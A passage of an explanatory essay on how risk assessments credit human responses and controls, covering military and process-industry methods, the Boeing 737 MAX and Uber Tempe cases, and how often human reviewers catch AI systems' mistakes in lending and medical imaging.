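The Department of Defense uses a separate scale for software, partly because it considers the probability that a single software function will fail very hard to determine and impossible to base on past data. The *software control category* describes how much authority the software has and what could keep its mistakes from causing a mishap. Analysts combine the category with severity to get a *criticality index*, and software rated 1 needs the most checking. The examples below apply the categories to the gas plant.

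| Category | Example | Index if Catastrophic | Index if Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software opens the gas valve and nobody can intervene | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software opens the valve, but an independent device has time to close it; or a display tells an operator to act at once | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Software requests the opening, an operator must confirm it, and there are several independent protections | 2 | 3 |
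| 4. Influential | Software reports trends that help an operator plan maintenance, with no action needed to prevent a mishap | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Software orders office supplies | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows show that when the outcome is Catastrophic, giving an operator or an independent device time to intervene doesn't reduce the required checking at all. The index improves only when the software can't complete the action alone and redundant protection is also present. This is much stricter than ISO 26262, where a fatal event can drop from level D to level B if the driver can easily control it.

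A note on displays in the definition of the second category assumes that the time available to the operator "does not exceed" the time needed to respond. Read literally, this means the operator has just enough time or too little. The drafters may have meant the opposite, but an analyst should not take the category as evidence that the operator can respond in time.

Developers use the criticality matrix to determine what work to do, and the department also says that it isn't an assessment of risk, although it looks like one. If they skip the work for an index of 1, the programme must record a High risk, and its manager must decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. For an index of 2, the recorded risk is Serious. An optimistic category can therefore reduce both the checking required and the risk the programme records if that checking isn't done.

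### Adding a third axis to the matrix

Other proposals score the controls themselves. In *Risk Assessment Using the Three Dimensions*, Clifford Watson, a safety engineer at NASA, suggested keeping severity and likelihood and adding level of control as a third dimension. His levels run from 0, for eliminating the risk by design, to 5, for protective clothing and equipment, with substitution, safety devices, warnings and procedures in between. He charts each cause of a hazard as a column on the usual matrix, with taller columns for weaker types of control. Managers who see only the usual matrix may never learn what the controls are, and the columns would at least show them that a hazard depends on, say, a warning sign.

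Watson's own example shows how credit can still get into the other scores. Watson lists five reasons a pressure vessel might rupture and rates the severity as Catastrophic for three of them, including poor maintenance. The severity for an inadequate design is only Marginal, because a "hydro test will identify" the problem. A hydro test fills the vessel with liquid under pressure to check that it holds. But the test can miss a weakness, and a vessel that bursts in use because of a bad design can be just as deadly as one that bursts because of rust. Credit for the test belongs in the likelihood score or on the third axis.

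The likelihood scale also reflects the controls. It comes from NASA's space shuttle programme, where "Improbable" meant, among other things, that strong controls were in place. The third axis therefore partly repeats the likelihood rating. It is harmless as a label, but anyone who used it to lower the risk rating further would be counting the controls twice.

The height of a column can also mislead. A vehicle hitting the vessel is rated Probable and Catastrophic, and its controls (gates and lights) are at level 3. Relief valve failure is rated Improbable and Catastrophic, and its control (an annual test) is at level 4. The valve gets the taller column although the collision is plainly more urgent. Watson tells readers to consider a column's position as well as its height, which helps. The hazard of inadequate design gets the best possible score, 0, because the vessel has a "qualified designer",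 which is a generous reading of eliminating a risk by design.

### Replacing likelihood with the type of control

The *Serious incident and fatality prevention model* from WorkSafe Saskatchewan, a Canadian workplace safety body, goes further and replaces likelihood with the highest level of control in place. Its matrix plots severity against that level, which runs from elimination down to protective equipment and then no controls. Employers deal first with hazards that score 10 or more.

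The ranking of controls depends largely on how far workers' behaviour can defeat them. Workers can't defeat elimination, but they can defeat substitution, for instance by going back to the old chemical. Engineering controls depend somewhat on what workers do, administrative controls depend heavily on it, and protective equipment depends on it most. The ranking works well for judging escape routes because they help only if people use them.

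The matrix is quick to fill in and avoids guesses about rare events. But it can't distinguish a hazard that arises every day from one that arises once a century. It also ranks a control by its type, so a badly maintained guard could score better than an excellent procedure. These faults are probably acceptable for an employer deciding which potentially fatal hazards to look at first. They would matter much more if someone used the score to decide that a hazard needed no further work.

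### Leveson's proposal

Leveson considers likelihood impossible to predict accurately and has proposed replacing it with the strength of the controls. Stakeholders first list and rank the losses they want to avoid. Analysts rate each hazard's severity by the losses linked to it. They then use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe actions by people or computers and the scenarios that could lead to them. Each cause gets a rank from 1 to 4 based on the best control designers could apply to it.

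| Rank | Potential control | Example at the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design eliminates the cause | A gas that isn't toxic |
| 2 | Design makes the cause rarer or controls it | A pipe with fewer joints |
| 3 | Design or operating procedures detect the cause and limit its effects | A shut-off valve, or the alarm and refuge |
| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | An evacuation drill |

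In one scenario from a helicopter analysis, the crew might not press the pedals far enough to counter the twisting force of the main rotor, because they don't realise that they need to. Faulty instruments could cause this, and duplicate instruments would help. Confusion about which mode the automation is in could also cause it, and the system would then need a clearer design. In a conventional assessment, analysts might write only that the crew would respond correctly.

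Leveson supports the proposal with two cases. In one, researchers compared an STPA of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with the official risk assessment. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as Catastrophic but Improbable, citing duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that duplicate hardware doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy has it, and that rigorous development doesn't correct bad requirements. The STPA found realistic scenarios leading to every failure the official assessment had dismissed as improbable.

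The official assessment, dated 2012, also covered losses one at a time. A crew might cope with losing the heading display or radio contact, but struggle with losing both in poor visibility. The assessment didn't include that combination, even though a loss of communication between a Black Hawk crew, air controllers and fighter pilots had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994.

The other case concerns the software that keeps a naval vessel in position. The vessel entered service based on the official assessment, and the STPA results were ignored. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like" one of the STPA scenarios.

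These cases are good evidence that the official assessments missed important scenarios and assumed too much about operators, but much weaker evidence for the new ranking. Even Leveson, who developed STPA, calls the evidence "anecdotal". An analysis that produces many scenarios will often include one resembling the next accident, so it would help to know how many other scenarios each analysis listed. More importantly, the cases compare two ways of finding hazards and don't test whether hazards ranked 4 cause more accidents than those ranked 2.

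The ranking is also unclear about where human action belongs. Rank 3 includes operating procedures, while rank 4 covers training and procedures. An engineer could give the walk to the refuge a 3 as a response to a detected release, or a 4 as something workers learn in a drill. A shut-off valve that works without human action also gets a 3. Leveson accepts that the ranking may be too simple and suggests scoring how well a control works within each rank. She argues that it is still better to assume stronger controls make a hazard less likely than to apply old failure rates to a new system. That seems right for a new design with no history, but a plant with good records of how often its alarm fails would lose information by switching to a rank.

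In an earlier NASA project on air traffic control, Leveson's team scored proposed software tools partly on whether they might reduce controllers' awareness of the traffic, and on how they would change the skills controllers need to monitor the tools and take over from them. An escape score could usefully include such effects, because a tool can make its own failures harder to escape, and a score based only on the controls available on the first day would not reflect this.

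In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a thesis that Leveson supervised, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) developed the idea into an alternative to the US military matrix. They replaced probability with the effectiveness of mitigation and applied the method to a future military helicopter. Their method also assesses severity after mitigation, so scoring controls separately doesn't by itself keep severity fixed. If the same crew response improved both ratings, the helicopter would get the double credit that turned level B into level A for the accelerating car.

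## Deciding how much a human response may count

Before including a person's response in a likelihood rating or a separate escape score, an analyst has to decide how much credit, if any, the response deserves. Chemical plants and airlines both rely on people to notice a fault and stop it from becoming an accident, but they credit those responses differently. Process engineers usually assume that a trained operator fails one time in ten, while aircraft engineers may assume that a trained crew succeeds and may lower the severity class as a result.

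### What must hold before a response earns credit

Suppose the gas plant has a control room as well as a workshop. The pressure in the pipe starts to fall half an hour before a corroded joint gives way, and an operator who notices can shut a valve upstream. The analyst should count on the operator only if all five of these conditions hold.

| Condition | At the gas plant | What would rule out the credit |
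|---|---|---|
| A signal the person will notice | A low-pressure alarm sounds in a control room that always has someone in it | Dozens of other alarms sound at the same time |
| Enough time | The operator can notice, decide and act within the half hour | The joint bursts without warning |
| A known action | Written instructions name the valve to shut | The operator has to work out an unfamiliar fault |
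| Authority and means | The operator may stop production without asking, and can turn the valve | A manager has to agree first, or the valve has seized |
| Independence from the failure | The alarm and the operator still work after whatever caused the leak | The operator caused the leak by mistake |

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives aircraft makers similar guidance. They should verify that the system gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time.

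It is easy to overestimate how reliably people notice a signal. Operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds, according to *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010). *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* notes that nuisance alarms and "alarm floods", in which many alarms go off together, also affect how dependable operators are.

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* is a 2026 conference paper by three process safety consultants, Bridges, Dowell and Massello. They ask practical questions about whether the operator has the means to respond, such as whether the operator is strong enough to close the valve by hand. A drill can also reveal that someone has locked the valve or that the wrench is missing.

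Independence is probably the easiest condition to overlook. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response by an operator whose own mistake started the problem, because the fatigue, distraction or bad instructions that led to the mistake may also affect the response. Shared equipment can also undermine independence. In one of their examples, operators switch from a nearly empty storage tank to a fuller one. The ordinary low-level alarm gets no credit, because operators already use that level reading to decide when to switch. A second alarm, driven by the plant's separate safety system, can get credit because it leaves more than an hour to act. The plant must also have a written guide to the response and have each operator practise it once a year.

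One operator also shouldn't count as several protections. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* reproduces a diagram from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instruments, that lists operator supervision more than once. An analyst who gave full credit each time would be assuming that an operator who missed the first alarm was no more likely to miss the second.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson writes that safety at the Texas City refinery, the site of a fatal explosion in 2005, depended on operators acting correctly and promptly. But their procedures were inadequate, their control board didn't give them accurate information, and some alarms and level sensors were out of order. The operators had neither a dependable signal nor a clear action to take, so an assessment should have given no credit for their response, however skilled they were.

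### Layer of protection analysis

Process engineers commonly use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough protection. The analyst starts with the unmitigated consequence and estimates how often the event that begins the accident (the *initiating event*) occurs. Each protection that works independently of that event and of the other protections is an *independent protection layer*, or IPL. Its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. The analyst multiplies:

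Frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

The company compares the result with the highest frequency it will tolerate for an accident of that severity. If the result is too high, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

*Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023), a set of training slides, gives the example of a distillation column that loses its cooling water, ruptures and catches fire. The cooling water fails four times a year.

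| Layer | Chance that it fails | Accidents per year after counting it |
|---|---|---|
| The column's design copes with the loss of cooling | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| An operator responds to the alarm and stops the process | 0.15 | 0.0024 |
| A relief valve lets out the pressure | 0.1 | 0.00024 |
| Nothing nearby ignites the vapour | 0.3 | 0.000072 |

The result is one fire in about 14,000 years. Without the operator it would be one in about 2,100 years. The consequence is a fire in both cases, because LOPA counts the operator only in the likelihood. (The last layer needs some care, since a rupture that doesn't ignite still releases flammable vapour and should have its own line.)

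The multiplication works only if the layers are independent. The slides' figures imply that the operator and the relief valve both fail in 1.5% of cases. If careless maintenance left both the alarm and the valve out of action in 5% of cases, the fire would be more than three times as frequent as the table indicates.

### Time limits and the value of 0.1

The usual PFD for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1, which gives slightly more credit than the slides' 0.15. Bridges and colleagues treat 0.1 as the most credit a plant can claim, so even a plant with excellent operators can't claim 0.01. A plant that can't support 0.1 can't claim any credit for the response.

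They measure the time available in two ways. The *process safety time* is how long the process takes to reach the accident if nobody acts. The *maximum allowable response time* is how long the operator has before it is too late to act, and it should normally be no more than half the process safety time. It should also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. The response earns credit only if:

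time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ maximum allowable response time

The consultants allow an operator 5 minutes to decide in a simple process and 10 in a complex one, provided that the operator has a clear signal and a troubleshooting guide. An operator who has to diagnose a new kind of fault earns no credit under LOPA. This exclusion may matter more as plants automate. Leveson argues that operators increasingly supervise automatic controllers, and that they make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state.

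The consultants accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can act without other people and can see whether the action worked. If any of these conditions isn't met, the plant has to calculate a figure or collect data.

Under the halving rule, the gas plant operator with half an hour's warning has 15 minutes to respond. Noticing the alarm might take 1 minute, deciding what to do 5, and shutting the valve another 5, so the response qualifies. If every release gave this much warning, the likelihood would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 and the code would change from 1C to 1D. Without the warning, the code stays at 1C because workers have only a few minutes to reach the refuge, which is too little time to earn any credit. A LOPA analyst would probably not accept the earlier assumption that the alarm and refuge fail only one time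 in 20.

### The evidence for 0.1

Some of the evidence comes from a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. Bridges and colleagues report from it that control room staff have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance if they have 40. At 10 minutes, wrong diagnoses alone would use up the whole failure allowance of 0.1, leaving nothing for a broken alarm or a valve that won't turn. Plants where problems are difficult to diagnose should therefore give staff far more than the minimum time.

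For responses that need a calculation, the consultants adapted a method that US nuclear regulators published. They start with an error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by a practice factor and by penalties for poor working conditions. If each operator practises the response or performs it for real *n* times a year, the practice factor is:

(250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1,000)²

With one practice a year, the factor is about 27 and the error rate rises to 0.022. Slight fatigue, which the consultants regard as normal in the industry, doubles the rate, and high stress doubles it again to 0.088, which narrowly qualifies for the credit. If the response needs several people who have no agreed rules for spoken messages, two further penalties together multiply the rate by six to 0.53, and the response no longer qualifies. Even monthly practice would reduce the rate only to 0.12.

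Some of the penalties come from the consultants' internal data, so the second decimal place isn't very reliable. But the calculation shows that a value of 0.1 depends on decent conditions and isn't a general rate of human error.

The consultants' most direct evidence comes from drills at three chemical companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. Usually with little warning, a supervisor or colleague handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The companies tested 12 different responses a total of 98 times, and nobody failed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

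If the operators' true failure rate were one in ten, 98 successes in a row would happen only about three times in 100,000. Together, the drills suggest a failure rate below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence for any single response is much weaker, because none had more than 12 drills and some had only five. Operators who failed one time in ten would still pass five drills in a row 59% of the time. As with car drivers and class C2, a company needs 29 successes in a row to support a failure rate limit of 10%. Pooling the drills is reasonable only if the responses are similar, as the three sites believe they are.

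The drills also began when the operator received the card, so they didn't test whether operators notice alarms. They couldn't reproduce the stress of a real emergency either. The consultants suggest doubling the error rate to account for that stress, which would raise it from 3% to 6%. The total then stays below 10% only if the alarm fails or goes unnoticed no more than about 4% of the time. That may be achievable in a quiet control room, but the drills provide no evidence for it.

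### How aviation puts the crew into the severity class

Aircraft engineers rate *failure conditions*, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's severity classes describe effects on the crew as well as injuries, and each class has its own limit on how often a failure condition may occur.

| Class | Effect on the flight crew | Effect on other people | Highest acceptable frequency |
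|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that they can't be relied on to do their tasks properly | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Death or incapacity | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

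EASA, which uses nearly the same classes, explains where the last figure came from. Older aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

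Including workload makes sense because a crew struggling with one failure has less attention left for the next, so the extra work itself reduces safety. But the same table lets an expected response lower the class. If a fault would crash the aircraft unless the pilots corrected it, and the engineers expect them to correct it easily, the remaining effect is some extra work, which is classed as Minor or Major. The FAA lists the crew's ability to recognise a failure and "temper its effects" among the factors that can make a failure condition less severe. It adds that crew action should not replace proper system design.

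The credit is also all or nothing. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If the crew can recognise the indications and the necessary actions don't create too much work, engineers may treat the actions as "satisfactorily accomplished". A LOPA analyst would assume the same crew fails one time in ten.

The gap between the two approaches can be very large. The rules allow a Major failure condition to occur once in 100,000 flight hours. If the aircraft crashed whenever the crew failed to respond, and crews failed one time in ten, there would be a crash every million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a Catastrophic condition. To stay within that limit, crews would have to fail no more than one time in 10,000. Airline pilots may well be more reliable than plant operators at tasks they practise often, and many systems fail less often than the rules allow,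 but such a low rate of crew failure is still a lot to assume.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on this kind of credit for the 737 MAX, an older airliner updated with larger engines. The engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When either of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their control wheels and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

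According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as Major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls and follow a procedure they knew from memory. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator, and kept the same class.

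"Immediately" is a vague basis for a rating. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that the working assumption was a response within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. A few extra seconds were therefore enough to raise the failure condition by two severity classes.

The simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in service. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly and watched how pilots responded. They didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would have set off other warnings.

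On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the captain's controls to warn of a stall. The airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

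A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming the aircraft by hand.

After the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual addition that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same kind of fault. Flight data are consistent with the crew using the switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board, the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS made another nose-down movement.

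The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect the pilots' response. Of the five conditions, the most serious weakness was the lack of independence. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also filled the cockpit with other warnings, so the failure weakened the pilots' response, which was supposed to contain it. The Ethiopian crash suggests that knowing the right action wasn't enough, because the crew also had to take it before the aircraft became too hard to handle.

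Because of the lower rating, Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a Major hazard. No single failure may cause a Catastrophic condition, so a Catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could trigger MCAS.

The two crashes are enough to show that Boeing shouldn't have assumed crews would succeed every time. But three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, so they can't prove either that the rating was reasonable because one crew landed safely or that pilots can't cope because two crews crashed.

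### What regulators changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including reviewing similar assumptions on other airliners, developing tested methods for predicting how pilots respond, and requiring systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action. The FAA and industry had already said in a joint 2002 study that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

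Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading, and the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which instructed the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA proposed new rules on safety assessments in the Federal Register's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), and in August 2024 it replaced guidance from 1988.

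Under the new guidance, manufacturers should consider the errors crews can reasonably be expected to make after a failure. They should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. They should also allow for the number of failure conditions the crew faces at once. Losing a warning is a separate failure condition, rated Major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

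These are improvements, but an expected crew response can still lower the severity class. If a late response would have severe consequences, the guidance focuses mainly on the warnings and the crew's response, and does not automatically raise the class. When manufacturers check a crew's response, they may also assume that the warning works. The guidance describes one acceptable way to meet the rules, but a manufacturer can propose another. A repeat of the MAX rating now looks harder to justify to the FAA, though the guidance does not forbid it.

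EASA acknowledges that regulators sometimes accepted designs known to encourage crew errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate. Its rules now require equipment that helps crews manage the errors they are likely to make.

### The test driver in Tempe

Uber was testing self-driving software in a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, with a driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Unlike a pilot, who has a plane to fly, the driver had little to do except watch. On 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

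NTSB investigators reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. A warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the driver, who had been looking at a phone, to act. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of test drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

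The driver had the authority and means to act and knew how to brake, but received no timely signal. The driver therefore had to watch the road continuously and recognise that the software was making a mistake, which is much harder than responding to an alarm. Bridges and colleagues multiply the error rate by five for boring work that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes. For a response practised once a year, that factor alone raises the error rate from 0.022 to 0.11, so the response can no longer be credited.

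The driver's distraction was also a foreseeable result of the arrangement, because a car that usually drives itself correctly gives the person watching it few reasons to pay attention. Evidence about how quickly ordinary drivers brake would therefore have been a poor basis for relying on a test driver who was only supervising, especially after the software had performed well for long stretches.

### Why leaving people out also misleads

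These cases could lead an analyst to give people no credit at all, which would also be a mistake. EASA says flight crews make a "positive contribution" to safety because they can assess changing situations and make reasoned decisions. It also says that crew performance and error are significant factors in most airliner accidents. Both can be true because accident files mostly leave out flights on which a crew dealt with a fault and landed. The share of accidents that involve crew error therefore doesn't show how often crews fail. If engineers had found the faulty sensor after the earlier Lion Air flight, few people outside the airline would have heard of the crew that landed the aircraft safely.

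Replacing people with automatic devices can also cause harm. Bridges and colleagues favour human responses in some situations because an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. They also point out that instruments fail. Where a human response is too slow or unreliable, they recommend engineered protection, such as a key that an operator can't release until another valve is in the right position. They expect such a key system to fail only about one time in 100.

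Ignoring how people respond to a hazard can also misdirect safety spending. Suppose a reactor overheats once in 100 years, and operators who practise the response have an hour to prevent an explosion. Elsewhere in the plant, a pipe bursts without warning once in 200 years. Either the explosion or the burst would kill someone. If the analyst ignores the operators, the reactor looks twice as dangerous as the pipe. If the operators fail one time in ten, the reactor explodes once in 1,000 years, and the pipe is five times as dangerous. Halving the frequency of pipe bursts would then prevent five times as many fatal accidents as halving the frequency of overheating.

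In aviation, leaving out the crew altogether would make the severity classes almost useless, since many minor faults would eventually bring down an aircraft that nobody was flying. But engineers can include the crew without assuming that it always succeeds. They could give a fault such as the one in the 737 MAX two lines:

| Event | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS activates without cause and the crew corrects it promptly | Major | Frequency of activation × share of crews that respond in time |
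| MCAS activates without cause and the crew responds too late | Catastrophic | Frequency of activation × share of crews that respond too late |

If unwanted activations happened once in ten million flight hours, the second line would meet the limit of one in a billion only if no more than one crew in 100 responded too late. The FAA doesn't think anyone can estimate that share reliably. A manufacturer without good evidence could assume that every crew is too slow, and would then have to make the activation rarer than once in a billion flight hours. That seems the safer assumption for a fault that leaves the crew only seconds to act.

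## Rating an AI failure when a person checks the output

The 737 MAX example used two lines, one for crews that respond in time and one for crews that don't. The same layout suits an AI system whose output a person checks. The reviewer catches some mistakes and misses others, and the missed ones do most of the harm. An analyst can rate them in five steps:

1. State the wrong output or action, where it happens and whom it could hurt.
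2. Rate the harm as if nobody caught the mistake.
3. Estimate how often the AI system makes the mistake, and how often the reviewer would catch it in time.
4. Count the reviewer once, either in the likelihood or in a separate controllability score.
5. Record the ratings before and after review, with the evidence for the catch rate beside them.

For an AI system that recommends drug doses, the statement might read:

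> On one hospital ward, an AI system recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and the patient receives it and dies. The rating assumes the pharmacist's check is in place but can fail. The likelihood is the chance of this outcome per year.

Suppose the chance of such a recommendation is 1 in 200 a year. The rating on the US military matrix depends on how the analyst counts the pharmacist's check.

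| How the analyst counts the pharmacist | Severity | Likelihood | Code and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Catastrophic | 1 in 200, Occasional | 1C, High |
| In likelihood, catching two mistakes in three | Catastrophic | 1 in 600, Occasional | 1C, High |
| In likelihood, catching nine mistakes in ten | Catastrophic | 1 in 2,000, Remote | 1D, Serious |
| In severity, as if the check always worked | Negligible | 1 in 200, Occasional | 4C, Low |

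The last row leaves out deaths from mistakes the pharmacist misses, as the 3C rating did for the gas release. When the analyst counts the pharmacist's check in the likelihood, the code improves only if the pharmacist catches more than 80% of mistakes.

An analyst who prefers a controllability score could use the car industry's classes. A reviewer who catches two out of three mistakes would score C3, the same as having no reviewer, because C2 starts at 90%. Process engineers would also give this reviewer no credit.

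The catch rate covers more than the reviewer's eyesight. The mistake has to reach the reviewer, who has to recognise it and then stop it in time:

catch rate = share that reaches the reviewer × share the reviewer recognises × share the reviewer stops in time

If these are 90%, 90% and 95%, the catch rate is only 77%, and the overdose stays at 1C. The general conditions for crediting an operator also apply. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adds that the person must want to reduce the risk.

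### A lender's reviewers

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, keep the harm and the chance of catching a failure apart in one formula:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the AI system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level *A*. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. The three terms correspond to *f*, *q* and *H0* in the earlier formula for expected harm.

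Their worked example is a lender that uses an AI system to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails in 3% of decisions, and each failure that gets through costs an average of $50,000 in fines, legal costs and lost reputation. With almost full automation, 85% of failures get through. They assume that human reviewers catch 85% of failures, so 15% get through. The middle row below repeats the calculation for reviewers who catch half.

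| Failures that get through | Harmful decisions a month | Expected loss per decision | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25.5 | $1,275 | $1,275,000 |
| 50% | 15 | $750 | $750,000 |
| 15% | 4.5 | $225 | $225,000 |

The severity is $50,000 in every row. If an analyst also cut it to 15% of that figure because the reviewers catch most failures, they would count the reviewers twice and get an expected loss of about $34 a decision.

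The estimate of risk depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. Even if the true rate is much lower, hiring them would still be justified in the example, because they cost $100,000 a month and would pay for themselves by catching about 22% of failures.

Some failures in the example also never reach a reviewer. The lender's staff review only approvals above $10,000, so they don't see a mistake on a smaller loan or the refusal of someone who would have repaid. If one failure in five were of these kinds, even perfect reviewers would catch only 80% of failures.

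Two simplifications make the formula more favourable to review. Srivastava and Sah assume that a failure causes no loss if someone catches it, although checking takes time and may delay a customer's loan. They also leave out the harm that reviewers do by overruling correct decisions, which the earlier formula included as *gH2*.

### How often people catch AI mistakes

Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised crossover study that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites in a discussion of human oversight. Forty clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee MRI scans. Each read the same 200 cases twice, at least 14 days apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The researchers had shown them examples of the system's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

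With the AI system's help, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and they read the scans faster. But they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with AI help. In 132 of these mistakes, or 45.5%, the AI system was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

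The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' own remaining mistakes, not the share of AI mistakes that clinicians missed. An analyst needs the second rate, which is calculated from the readings in which the AI system was wrong, about 9.1% of the total.

| Clinician without AI | Clinician with the wrong AI diagnosis | Share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
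| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 6.1 of these 9.1 percentage points, so they caught about 67% of the AI's errors. Working alone on the same scans, they were right about 77% of the time, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

The third row suggests that the 132 cases somewhat overstate automation bias. Wrong advice is very unlikely to have corrected a clinician's mistake, so some of the changes in both directions are probably people giving different answers on different days.

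The clinicians also made errors on about one in 150 of the readings that the AI system got right. This rate was low enough that review clearly did more good than harm in this test. Review might not do more good than harm in a task where the AI system is almost never wrong.

The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI system had misled them. A company that asks its reviewers whether they are checking carefully will probably be told that they are.

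Other experiments found lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which the AI system failed to flag cancers. *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, from the North American radiologists' society (RSNA), reports a test of two ways for an AI system to explain its advice. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of how often clinicians reading heart traces accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat.

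| Task | Right when the AI system was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | About 67% | About 77% on the same scans without AI |
| Rating mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 19.8% of inexperienced readers' ratings, 45.5% of very experienced readers' | About 80% and 82% |
| Finding cancer on mammograms (AuntMinnie) | 39% | 71% |
| Diagnosis with explained advice (RSNA) | 23.6% or 26.1%, depending on the explanation | 92.8% or 85.3% with correct advice |
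| Heart traces (*Black Box Warning*) | About 75% | Not given |

None of these rates reaches the 90% that would earn credit in a chemical plant. They also vary too much for any single figure to serve as a default for "human review".

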